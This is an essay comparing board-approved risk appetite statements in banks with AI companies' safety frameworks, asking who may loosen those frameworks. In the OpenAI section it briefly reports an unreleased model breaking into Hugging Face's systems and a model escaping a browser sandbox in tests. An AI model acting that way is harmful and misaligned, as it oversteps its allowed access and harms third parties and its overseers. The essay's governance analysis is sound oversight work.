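# Board-approved risk appetite statements in banks as a model for AI safety frameworks

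## Risk appetite in banks and safety frameworks at AI companies

A risk appetite statement records how much risk, and what kinds, a bank will take to reach its business aims. Bank supervisors, the public authorities that continuously examine banks and can order them to correct faults, expect the board of directors to approve the statement and review it regularly. Executives then run the bank within the statement's limits.

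Companies that build advanced AI models publish safety frameworks, which have a similar purpose. In its framework, a company describes the model capabilities it considers dangerous and the safeguards it promises to have in place when a model acquires them. The first frameworks appeared in 2023, and companies have since rewritten them, sometimes in a weaker form. Giving the board responsibility for the framework, as banks do with risk appetite statements, could make the promises harder to weaken. How much that would change depends on what a bank's board controls.

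### The bank's vocabulary

The usual definitions come from *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), through which the G20 countries coordinate financial regulation. The FSB wrote them partly because the terms differed between countries and even within single banks.

*Risk capacity* is the most risk a bank calculates it could take, with its present resources, without breaching its obligations. These are mainly the capital and liquidity that regulators require and the bank's duties to depositors, shareholders and customers. Weak computer systems or a lack of expertise also reduce capacity. *Risk appetite* is the total level and types of risk the bank chooses to take within that capacity.

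A *risk limit* is a measurable cap that allots part of the bank's total risk appetite to a business line, a legal entity or a type of risk. The *risk profile* is the risk the bank is running at a given moment. A *limit breach* occurs when measured risk exceeds a limit. The risk appetite statement sets out the appetite in writing, using numbers for risks the bank can measure and words for those that are hard to measure, such as reputational damage or money laundering.

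A hypothetical bank measures risk by stress loss, the money it would lose in a severe recession that its risk staff have specified in advance. It calculates that it could lose $10bn and still meet every obligation, so $10bn is its capacity. The board sets an appetite of $6bn, which leaves a $4bn margin for calculation errors and bad luck. The executives then divide the $6bn among three business lines.

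| | Risk limit | Measured risk in January | Measured risk in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate lending | $3bn | $2.5bn | $2.6bn |
| Mortgages | $2bn | $1.4bn | $1.2bn |
| Trading | $1bn | $0.8bn | $1.3bn |
| Whole bank | $6bn (the appetite) | $4.7bn | $5.1bn |

In January every business line is within its limit. By June the traders have taken on more, and their measured risk is $0.3bn over their limit. This is a limit breach even though the bank as a whole is still $0.9bn under its appetite and far below its capacity. A bank sets limits for each line so that it notices trouble before the whole bank exceeds its appetite.

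The executives have three options, and not all of them need the board's approval. They can order the traders to cut their positions back to $1bn. They can move $0.4bn of unused allowance from mortgages to trading, so that the limits become $3bn, $1.6bn and $1.4bn and still add up to $6bn. The Financial Stability Board allows a business line to grow in this way, with approval from senior management and the board "as appropriate". Or they can ask the board to raise the total appetite to $6.4bn, which would still be well within the bank's capacity but which only the board can approve.

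The addition in the table is a simplification, because losses in one business line can cause losses in another. The Financial Stability Board tells banks to allow for this when they set limits. Capacity can also fall. After a bad year, the same bank might be able to bear only $7bn of losses, and its appetite of $6bn, which had looked cautious, would leave only $1bn to spare even if the bank had taken no new risks.

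### Why supervisors wanted it in writing

The rules grew out of the 2008 financial crisis. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, saw weaknesses during the crisis in how large banks governed themselves and managed risk. It responded with "heightened expectations" for them, as the OCC (2014) later recounted.

In October 2011 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) reported that effective risk appetite frameworks were not yet widely used in banks. The FSB defines a framework as the risk appetite statement together with the limits, controls and reporting systems around it, and it considered a framework effective if both the bank and its supervisor could measure it and act on it. A supervisor can do little with a statement that the bank takes a prudent approach to risk, because nothing in the bank's accounts could show it to be false.

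The FSB then reviewed how banks governed risk and published its findings in February 2013. One of the review's five recommendations was that the FSB write guidance on what an effective framework contains. The FSB published that guidance, the Principles, in November 2013. The Principles apply mainly to the largest institutions, those whose failure could endanger the financial system, and the FSB kept them general so that each bank could adapt them to its own business.

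The OCC went further and wrote standards that it could enforce against individual banks. It published a proposal in January 2014, received 25 comment letters and issued final guidelines that September for banks with average total assets of $50bn or more. The guidelines, known as the heightened standards, appear in the federal regulations as Appendix D to 12 CFR Part 30. Some commenters objected that the draft gave directors managerial work that would distract them from strategy and oversight. The OCC revised the text after the comments, but the concern is reasonable, and directors of an AI company could raise it about a technical document on model capabilities.

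### What an AI safety framework contains

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and the first company tried it that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

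Most AI companies' safety frameworks centre on the *capability threshold*, a described level of model ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or halt. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, calls this an "if-then" structure. The company tests whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. If it does, the company must judge whether the added safeguards are good enough to continue training the model or to release it. The Forum counts finance among the industries from which developers borrowed, but concedes that developers' estimates of risk are more qualitative than those of older industries.

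METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve had some provision for accountability and provided for their own revision. A company can therefore rewrite its framework without breaking it, just as a bank can change its risk appetite without breaching the old one.

The frameworks are also no longer purely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers the thresholds they use for catastrophic risk. Some companies now keep more than one document as a result. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May 2026 to show how its practices meet the Californian law and the European Union's code of practice, and said that its older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious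 risks.

That older document is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a convenient example because OpenAI has recently had to apply its strictest provisions. Version 2, published in April 2025, covers three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It applies only to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each area has two thresholds. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High capability could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones.

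In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only the goal. Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it must have security controls during development. A Critical model must have the safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI has no plan to release it. Until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would meet the Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

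OpenAI first applied the Critical rating on 1 September 2026, to a model called Astra. As part of the evidence, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser, escaped the barrier that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks that summer, after another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It continued smaller work under stricter controls but held back one large training run until 28 August. It then concluded that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September, with the most advanced cyber functions open at first only to a small group of testers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical'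 cybersecurity rating* reports that by November OpenAI had given a second model the same rating and released it to a few vetted customers.

The Critical rating therefore led to a delay and stronger safeguards, not a lasting stop, and the safeguards were then judged sufficient. OpenAI's account of Astra presents that judgment as the company's own and does not mention a decision by the board. On 18 August, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was therefore revising the document in the same weeks that it first had to apply the hardest part of it. A rewrite after a serious incident may well make the rules stricter, but the relevant question for the comparison with banks is who has to agree to it.

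### What directors do and what managers do

A board's responsibility for a risk appetite statement consists of three tasks. *Approving* means that the statement takes effect only with the board's consent, so the directors of the invented bank vote on the figure of $6bn. *Reviewing* means that they later ask whether $6bn is still right, given what has happened to the bank and its markets. *Overseeing* means that they monitor what the executives do under the statement. They compare the risk profile with the limits, ask about the trading breach in June and make sure that somebody deals with it.

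In some firms, senior managers approve the risk appetite statement and the board only "receives" or "notes" it. According to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), boards that approve the statement tend to understand the firm's risk appetite better than boards that note it. The FSB also wants supervisors to look for signs, for instance in board minutes, that directors did more than rubber-stamp management's proposal.

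Management does most of the work. The chief executive, the chief risk officer and the chief financial officer draft the statement, translate it into limits, and make sure the bank acts when risk approaches or exceeds a limit. The heads of the business lines keep their own risk within the limits and report breaches. Large banks also have *independent risk management*, a unit that measures and challenges risk-taking and does not report to the managers who take the risks. The executives also propose the number the board votes on, but they cannot adopt it without the board.

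At OpenAI, by contrast, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and "OpenAI Leadership" can approve or reject its recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the process a little more loosely, saying that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee.

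Executives take the individual decisions in banks too, where no board votes on every loan, so it would be unfair to make too much of their doing so at AI companies. The thresholds, and the duties that follow when a model crosses one, are the closer counterpart to the $6bn. In OpenAI's framework, the advisory group, made up of managers, approves the threat models from which the thresholds derive.

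### The changes at stake

A *unilateral management revision* is a change to a safety framework, or to how the company applies it, that executives make without the consent of the board or any outside body. Not every loosening of a framework fits this definition. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, dropped a pledge to stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain the model was safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments while "competitors are blazing ahead", and quotes a board member who defended the more flexible rules in writing. Since directors may favour a loosening or resist it, requiring their consent guards against executives acting alone but does not ensure that the board will reject the change.

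At the invented bank, raising the appetite from $6bn to $6.4bn needs the board's approval, but moving an allowance from mortgages to trading may not. The risk staff could also adopt a new method of calculating stress loss that lowers the traders' figure from $1.3bn to $0.9bn. This would remove the breach without a vote or a change to any limit. The Financial Stability Board excludes the models that measure risk from its definition of the risk appetite framework, although it makes the chief risk officer accountable for the models' integrity and has internal auditors assess them.

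An AI company's executives have similar choices. They can redraw a threshold or delete a promise to halt. They can keep the text but run different tests, or decide that a worrying result falls just short of Critical. They can also accept the rating and judge the safeguards sufficient. If the board owned the framework as a bank's board owns its risk appetite statement, which of these decisions could the executives no longer make alone?

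## How bank rules give the board control of the risk appetite statement

At a large national bank in the United States, executives need the consent of the board or its risk committee to adopt a risk appetite statement, raise the total risk appetite, significantly change the rules around it, or dismiss the head of the risk unit. They can often divide the appetite among business lines without that consent, and they have considerable freedom in how they measure risk. These powers follow from the OCC's heightened standards and the principles of the Financial Stability Board (FSB).

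The OCC wrote the heightened standards as guidelines, with "should" where a regulation would have "must". But the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell warns that a bank that does not comply can face informal enforcement and, if it does not correct the fault, a public order.

The OCC has amended the text only once. In April 2026 the OCC and FDIC (the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits) published a joint rule against criticising banks over *reputation risk*. They define this as possible harm to a bank's public image for reasons not clearly and directly related to its financial or operational condition. The rule took effect in June and removed reputation risk from the list of risks that a bank's framework should cover. The seven remaining risks are credit, interest rate, liquidity, price, operational, compliance and strategic risk.

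The OCC's reasons have some bearing on risks that are hard to measure. Its analysts used software to score the subjectivity of supervisors' notes from 0 to 1. Notes that mentioned reputation averaged 0.41, compared with 0.28 for those that did not. The analysts also found that reputation ratings did not help predict bank failures once they had accounted for the OCC's other ratings. The rule restricts the agencies, so directors may still include reputation in their own statement, as the FSB recommends.

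The amendment did not change any clause about the board. In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the threshold for its guidelines from $50bn to $700bn, but in late August 2026 the guidelines still applied to banks with $50bn or more in assets.

### Writing and approving the statement

The risk appetite statement is the basis of a larger document, which the OCC calls the risk governance framework. Independent risk management designs the framework, and the board or its risk committee approves it (paragraph II.A). The framework contains the limits for the bank's main activities and the *delegations of authority*, a list of the decisions that the board allows particular executives and management committees to make without its consent.

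The risk unit measures the risks taken by what the OCC calls front line units. These include any part of the bank that earns revenue or cuts costs, such as trading and lending, and the operations and technology staff who support it. No front line executive may oversee the risk unit.

However, front line units set their own limits as part of the written policies they must keep (II.C.1(b)). The risk unit sets separate limits on concentrations, such as heavy lending to a single industry. Together, the limits must keep the bank's risk within the figures in the risk appetite statement (II.F). The head of trading at the invented bank may therefore strongly influence the trading limit, but she cannot choose a figure that takes the bank's total above $6bn.

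The qualitative part of the statement describes a sound risk culture and explains how the bank will assess and accept risks (II.E). The numerical limits cover earnings, capital and liquidity, and should draw on stress tests where appropriate. The OCC says these limits should leave a buffer and prompt managers and directors to reduce risk before the bank is in danger. For the invented bank, which could bear losses of $10bn, an appetite of $9.9bn would be within capacity but give almost no warning.

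The OCC defines risk appetite as the risk that "the board of directors and management" are willing to assume, so it is meant to reflect the judgment of both. Since executives draft the statement, the board's power is mainly to reject the draft or send it back.

Two of the FSB's requests make the statement easier for directors to use. A bank should record the main assumptions behind its business plans at the time the board approved them. If the directors agreed to $6bn because they expected steady house prices, they can check a year later whether prices held steady. A bank may spread its risk appetite over several documents, but together they should form a "coherent whole" that gives the board a compact view.

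The OCC also connects the risk appetite statement to the bank's commercial plans. The chief executive prepares a strategic plan spanning at least three years, and the board evaluates and approves it. The plan must cover how the bank will update its risk governance framework as its risks change under the plan (II.D). An executive who proposes to double the bank's lending therefore has to show the directors how that would affect the limits.

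### Reviews, reports and breaches

The board or its risk committee must review and approve the statement at least once a year, and sooner if the bank's risks, strategy or markets change materially (II.G.1). Directors who approved $6bn in January must reconsider the figure by the following January, even if no executive has asked for a change. The OCC does not specify what happens to the old statement if the board misses the deadline.

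Between approvals, independent risk management compares the bank's risk profile with its risk appetite and reports to the board or risk committee at least quarterly (II.G.3). Front line units check whether they are within their own limits and report to independent risk management, also at least quarterly. The OCC expects more frequent reports where risks are large or volatile. A quarterly report on a trading desk would often arrive too late to be of much use, since traders can change their positions in minutes.

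When someone exceeds a limit, the bank should follow a procedure written in advance (II.H). Staff must identify the breach and grade its severity by its effect on the bank. In the June breach at the invented bank, the traders went 30% over their limit but the whole bank stayed within its appetite, so staff might grade the breach as moderate. The grade helps determine whom they inform, which can include the board, the head of the business line, the risk unit, the internal auditors and the OCC. Someone must also describe in writing how the bank has resolved the breach or will resolve it.

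Breaches must also have consequences, which should reflect their size, frequency and recurrence. A trading head who exceeds the limit every June should face heavier consequences than one who exceeds it once. The OCC also tells banks to build the limits into their pay and performance programmes, which gives managers a personal reason to stay within them.

Because each bank writes its own procedure, a small breach need not go to the directors at once. They might first learn of the traders' $0.3bn from the next quarterly report. At a minimum, the FSB expects the chief risk officer to promptly tell the board and the chief executive about any material breach that could push the whole firm over its appetite. It also expects the board to discuss breaches and make sure managers act on them.

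Internal auditors or an outside firm also assess, at least once a year, whether the framework is well designed, works, and complies with the OCC's standards. They report to the board's audit committee. They must look for the root cause of any material problem and say how well the business lines and the risk unit dealt with it.

### Changing the framework

Under paragraph III.A, the board or its risk committee approves "any significant changes" to the risk governance framework and monitors compliance with it. This is probably the most useful clause in the document for a company worried that management could revise its framework unilaterally. A bank executive who thinks a rule is outdated or commercially harmful may be right, but she has to persuade the directors before she can drop it.

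The OCC does not define "significant." Independent risk management reviews and updates the framework at least annually, and its staff have to judge which of their own edits are important enough for a board vote. Several edits that look minor individually could together make the framework much weaker. The directors could notice this at their yearly vote on the statement or from the auditors' yearly assessment, but only if somebody shows them the old text next to the new one.

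A board could reduce this problem by defining the word. For example, it could require its own vote on every change that raises a limit, removes a reporting duty or widens an executive's authority. The OCC does not ask for such a list, but it expects the framework to contain the board's delegations, and the list would fit naturally with them.

### The people the directors rely on

Directors meet a few times a year and mostly see what managers show them. Their vote would give them little control if the chief executive also controlled the information they based it on. The OCC tries to prevent this by protecting the head of independent risk management, whom it calls the *chief risk executive*.

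The chief risk executive ranks one level below the chief executive but has unrestricted access to the board and its committees. The board or its risk committee approves the chief risk executive's appointment, removal and annual pay (I.E.7). A chief executive who wants a more compliant risk executive must therefore justify the replacement to the directors.

The risk unit must also report disagreements about material risks. If its assessment differs from a front line unit's, it must tell both the chief executive and the board or risk committee. If its assessment differs from the chief executive's, it must tell the board or risk committee (II.C.2(f)). Suppose the risk staff at the invented bank calculate a stress loss of $1.8bn on mortgages and the chief executive insists on $1.2bn. The directors should hear both figures and the reasons for the gap. They should also hear of any significant case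 in which the chief executive has not followed the framework or has let a business line ignore it.

Speaking up takes some courage. The chief risk executive works with the chief executive every day and sees the directors far less often, so may prefer to settle an argument quietly. The OCC's rules make it harder to punish someone for speaking up, but they cannot force anyone to do so.

At least two directors must be independent of management (III.D). They may not be, or have been in the previous three years, officers or employees of the bank or its parent company. They may not be immediate family of anyone who was an executive officer in that period, and they must meet a stock exchange's definition of independence. On a board of ten, this clause alone would allow the other eight to be executives.

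The OCC lets directors rely on reports from the risk unit and internal auditors, rather than risk models of their own, to "question, challenge, and when necessary, oppose" what managers propose (III.B). The bank must train its directors in its complex products and major risks, and the board must assess its own performance every year. An AI company's directors could work similarly if somebody independent of the research and product teams wrote their reports.

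The OCC also has rules on which board is in charge when a bank belongs to a holding company with its own directors, as many do. A bank may adopt its parent's framework unchanged only if the two have substantially the same risks, for instance because the bank holds at least 95% of the parent's assets. Otherwise it generally needs its own framework, which should ensure that decisions by the parent's board and managers do not endanger the bank. Such a bank may still reuse suitable parts of the parent's framework, in consultation with the OCC.

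### How a supervisor can tell that the board decided

A board can vote for a risk appetite statement without scrutinizing it, so the FSB asks supervisors to check that directors did more than note or rubber-stamp it. Supervisors should also look for evidence that directors understand how managers interpret and apply the limits. They can find this evidence in board papers, minutes and the bank's risk reports, or by interviewing directors.

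If board minutes record only the approval of a $6bn risk appetite, they show only that a vote took place. They are better evidence that the board scrutinised the figure if they also record a director's question about why it was not $5bn, the chief risk officer's answer, and what the board changed as a result. Staff can write minutes that overstate how much scrutiny took place, which is one reason to speak to the directors as well.

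The board should also discuss with supervisors how it sets and monitors the risk appetite, and any material change to it (4.1(j)). Supervisors should regularly ask about changes to the framework, breaches of limits and significant departures from the statement. The FSB does not require the supervisor's permission for a change, but a board that wants to loosen its appetite knows it will have to defend the decision to an informed outsider who has probably seen what other banks are doing.

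Some countries have a separate supervisory board without executives, while in others executives and outside directors sit on the same board. The FSB did not want to favour either arrangement, so its document uses "board" for the oversight and management functions in general. Board approval therefore does not always mean approval by people independent of management.

### A request for another $1bn

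The division of power is easiest to see when a business line wants a higher limit. Suppose the traders at the invented bank have cut their measured risk back to $1bn. The head of corporate lending, who has a limit of $3bn and measured risk of $2.6bn, wants to make several large loans and asks for a limit of $4bn.

| | Present limit | New limit with an offset | New limit without an offset |
|---|---|---|---|
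| Corporate lending | $3bn | $4bn | $4bn |
| Mortgages | $2bn | $1bn | $2bn |
| Trading | $1bn | $1bn | $1bn |
| Sum of limits | $6bn | $6bn | $7bn |
| Appetite approved by the board | $6bn | $6bn | $6bn |

To offset the increase, the executives can take $1bn of allowance from the mortgage business, which has a limit of $2bn and measured risk of $1.2bn. That leaves $0.8bn unused, and the business can free the other $0.2bn by selling some of its loans. In a footnote, the FSB mentions both transferring unused allowance and reducing risk in another part of the firm.

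It is less clear who has to approve the transfer. The FSB has the chief risk officer approve business-line limits together with the chief executive and the chief financial officer, but it asks for the board's approval of an increase like this one only "as appropriate". The transfer meets the OCC's requirement on totals, because the limits still add up to $6bn. However, the limits for material activities are part of the framework, and the board approves significant changes to the framework. Who approves the transfer will usually depend on what the board has delegated to executives. If the directors have let executives move up to $0.5bn between business lines, this larger transfer goes to the board. If they set no ceiling, the executives may well be able to make it alone.

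The transfer can raise the bank's actual risk considerably. Before the transfer, measured risk totalled $4.8bn, with $2.6bn in corporate lending, $1.2bn in mortgages and $1bn in trading. If corporate lending then uses its whole new limit and the other two stay at their limits, the total rises to $6bn. The bank has taken on $1.2bn of additional risk without changing its risk appetite. The directors accepted this possibility when they voted for $6bn, but if measured risk had been $4.8bn for years, some of them may have stopped expecting it to reach $6bn.

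Without an offset, the limits add up to $7bn, which exceeds the $6bn appetite in the statement. The executives cannot fix this among themselves and must ask the board to raise the appetite to $7bn, which would reduce the margin below the bank's capacity from $4bn to $3bn. If the chief risk executive thinks the increase is unwise and the chief executive disagrees, the directors should hear about the disagreement before they vote. They can refuse, or agree to $6.5bn and have the managers offset the remaining $0.5bn elsewhere. An increase of a sixth would surely count as material, so the board should also discuss it with the supervisor.

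The same footnote in the FSB's principles mentions a third option, increasing the bank's capacity, for instance by selling new shares. Whether this helps depends on how the directors expressed the appetite. If they approved a fixed $6bn, the new capital makes the bank safer but leaves the limits unchanged. If they approved 60% of capacity, raising capacity from $10bn to about $11.7bn also raises the appetite to $7bn, and corporate lending can have its $4bn without another vote on the appetite. Directors who want to keep that decision would do better to approve a fixed sum.

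### Changing the measurement instead

The head of corporate lending might be able to make the loans she wants without a higher limit if the risk staff adopted a more lenient method of calculating stress loss. If loans that used to count as $4bn of stress loss now count as $3bn, the bank can make loans that would otherwise have needed a higher limit, without reporting a breach.

The FSB leaves the models that measure risk out of the framework and refers readers to separate guidance from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the international body that sets standards for banks. The OCC comes a little closer to including them, because it defines the risk profile as an assessment made with methods "consistent with the risk appetite statement" (I.E.11). A board could write the severity of the assumed recession, or even the method, into the statement, and managers would then need the board's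 consent to change them. However, the OCC does not tell boards to do this, and in these guidelines it does not require a vote on each model.

Leaving most of this to specialists makes sense because methods improve, and a bank that had to wait for the next board meeting to correct a faulty one would measure its risk wrongly in the meantime. The protection is that the risk staff choose the method, rather than the corporate lenders. The risk staff work under an executive whom the board can keep in post against the chief executive's wishes, and internal auditors assess their work. This protection is weaker than a board vote, and it depends heavily on the risk staff being truly independent.

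### Rules in other places

Regulators elsewhere also make the board responsible for risk appetite. They differ more in how much procedure they prescribe and what they require banks to disclose to outsiders.

Under the Basel Committee's 2015 corporate governance principles, the board establishes the risk appetite together with senior management and the chief risk officer, and oversees the bank's adherence to it. As in the heightened standards, the board or its risk committee approves the dismissal of the chief risk officer. The bank should also disclose the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor, which would make it awkward for a chief executive to remove a chief risk officer for being critical.

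The Federal Reserve, which supervises the parent companies of American banks, issued guidance in February 2021 (SR 21-3) on what makes a large firm's board effective. Under the guidance, an effective board sets a clear and consistent direction for strategy and risk appetite, holds senior managers to account and supports the independence of the risk and audit staff. The guidance contains much less step-by-step procedure than the OCC's paragraphs on limits and breaches.

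European Union law requires a bank's management body to approve and periodically review the bank's strategies and policies for taking risk. A bank cannot remove its head of risk management unless the management body, acting in its supervisory function, agrees. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks under this law, published a guide on governance and risk culture in 2025 that sets out how it expects banks to use their risk appetite frameworks. In its supervisory statement on board responsibilities, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority expects a measurable statement of risk appetite that the board clearly owns and the bank uses in its main business decisions.

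Australia's regulator, APRA, has stricter reporting rules. Its binding standard, CPS 220, requires the board to approve a risk appetite statement that sets the maximum level of each material risk the institution is willing to bear. The institution must send APRA the statement within ten business days of the board's approval. The board can still decide to accept more risk, but the institution must send APRA any material revision by the same deadline. It must also report any significant breach of its risk management framework within ten business days of becoming aware of it.

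## Who can change an AI company's safety framework, and what has been changed

Executives at Anthropic, like those at a large American bank, need the board's approval to rewrite the company's main risk document. Anthropic nevertheless narrowed its security standard in 2025, and in 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause. OpenAI made its requirements depend partly on what rivals do, and in August 2026 it announced another rewrite.

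### Anthropic's amendment rule

Anthropic's safety framework is its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. Under it, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose any change. The board approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog.

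The OCC's rule for banks applies only to "significant" changes. On paper, Anthropic's rule is broader and requires the directors to approve any change, whether a new threshold or a new footnote.

The rule is weaker on timing. The OCC expects a bank's board to vote every year, but Anthropic sets no interval at which its board must review the policy, and the rule leaves it to executives to propose changes. An outside reviewer checks roughly once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could find that Anthropic published a report late, but would not assess whether a threshold is too high.

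A change can take effect before the public is told about it. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies showing the edits for several versions, including 2.2 and 3.1, but lists none for version 3.0, a complete rewrite of the policy.

The amendment rule applies only to changes to the policy's text. Anthropic can loosen its safeguards in other ways, most of which do not need a board vote.

| Decision at Anthropic | Who makes it | Board's part | Trust's part | Public notice |
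|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the policy, including a threshold | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose | Approves | Gives advice | New text by the effective date, with a changelog |
| Interpret and apply the policy | Responsible Scaling Officer | Policy silent | Policy silent | Policy silent |
| Find the risks of current models acceptable | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Learns afterwards | Learns afterwards | Risk Report, with redactions |
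| Find them acceptable largely because other companies' models pose similar risks | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with the board and Trust | Approves | Approves | Risk Report, with redactions |
| Change a goal in the safety roadmap | Policy silent | Receives the roadmap | Receives the roadmap | Redacted roadmap, with updates |

Anthropic promises a *Risk Report* every three to six months that assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether the benefits justify those dangers. Normally the two executives approve the report and then send it to the board and the Trust. But if the case for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the Trust must both approve it. This would apply, for example, if Anthropic concluded that a model could help a skilled team build a weapon, but that the team could get the same help from a competitor's model.

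This is a stronger check than the amendment rule because the Trust has to consent, not merely advise. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes it as an additional commitment for special cases. However, the policy does not specify who judges whether the comparison with rivals played a "major role". Executives who wanted to avoid a vote would have a reason to base their argument on something else.

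The *roadmap* sets out Anthropic's planned safety work. The company describes these plans as public goals rather than "hard commitments", and promises to try not to lower a goal simply because it cannot meet it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the old wording of goals that the company has completed or meaningfully changed. One of these was to build an internal system that finds ways around the model's safeguards at least as well as the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. The company set this goal in February 2026 with a deadline of January 2027, and reported in October that it had succeeded. An archive like this lets directors and outsiders compare the company's earlier goals with its current ones.

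### Changing the tests

In October 2024, Anthropic adopted version 2.0 of its policy, which reduced its board's control over how models are tested. The company stopped using tests specified in advance and instead required staff to argue, from the best available evidence, that a model was far enough below each threshold. According to its changelog, this was more practical than having the board approve tests beforehand because the best tests changed so often.

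That is a sensible reason, and it resembles the case for leaving a bank's risk models to specialists. But the arrangement gives the people who choose the tests a lot of power. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that staff had replaced the tasks the policy named for testing a model's autonomy without updating the policy, which was ambiguous about whether they had to. Anthropic believed the new test was better, and if so, the change did no harm. But it was close to a unilateral revision by management, because the company changed how it applied the policy without following the procedure for amending it.

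The same review found that Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months because the company thought the short deadline led to rushed tests. The delay was minor, and the explanation is plausible. But if the traders at the invented bank slightly exceeded their $1bn limit and the bank then doubled it, a supervisor would want to know whether the original limit had been too low or just inconvenient.

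### Who decides at the other companies

At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the executives' decisions on safeguards. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee can also delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns.

Delaying a release is different from approving the rules. If executives raised a threshold, the committee could still hold back the next model that benefited from the change. But it would have to object to one model after another, when the company had a finished product to sell, whereas a bank's directors can refuse a higher limit once. OpenAI also describes the power as one over releases, but a Critical model requires safeguards during development too, and the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems had not been released.

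OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, has a chapter on changes that covers an "update and approval process" and assessments of the framework itself. The older Preparedness Framework also contains practices that go beyond current law, and the newer document's procedure for changes may not protect all of them.

At Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, a committee called the Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google (2026). In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a rule that developers must write a safety case for any model that reaches its capability thresholds. A safety case is an argument that their safeguards reduce severe risks to an acceptable level. The company will make the model generally available only if the "appropriate corporate governance body" approves the case. That body could consist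 of directors, executives or both.

Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024 and new versions in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The latest, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), adds a section on governance. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls that section "thin" and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders. The commentary considers the update an improvement overall, partly because the new version strengthens security against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

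Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also appear in METR's list of twelve frameworks, all of which provided for their own revision. METR listed Meta's as the Frontier AI Framework. A later Meta document, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2*, covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control over AI.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals, April 2025

Under its original Preparedness Framework, OpenAI would not release a model that posed more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). Version 2 allowed the company to release a model rated High if it had sufficient safeguards. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* (AINews) reports that Version 2 also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune interpreted this to mean that OpenAI might release a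 model that posed a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

AI safety and security experts disagreed about the new version, and some praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily. AINews linked the clause about rivals to growing competitive pressure. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), emphasised a sharper focus on particular risks and stronger requirements for minimising them. In the framework, OpenAI explained that its models had so far been too weak to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, even without safeguards, but that this was about to change. That is a good reason to plan safeguards earlier, but it does not explain why OpenAI should lower them in response to a rival's behaviour.

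A reasonable argument for the clause is that OpenAI protects the public less by withholding its own model if anyone can already obtain the same dangerous capability from another company. But several companies may reason the same way. One developer could release a model with poor safeguards, a second could relax its requirements in response, and a third could then cite both to justify doing the same.

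The clause also allows OpenAI to loosen its requirements without rewriting the framework. If the invented bank's directors had approved an appetite of $6bn, "or more if our competitors take more", the executives could exceed $6bn without another vote. Directors who approve a clause like this need to decide who may use it. At Anthropic, an argument that depends heavily on rivals goes to the board and the Trust. If an adjustment at OpenAI follows the usual procedure for safeguards, the executives decide and the board's committee oversees them.

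OpenAI's executives have authority over individual safeguards, but this does not show that management revised the framework in April 2025 without the directors' consent.

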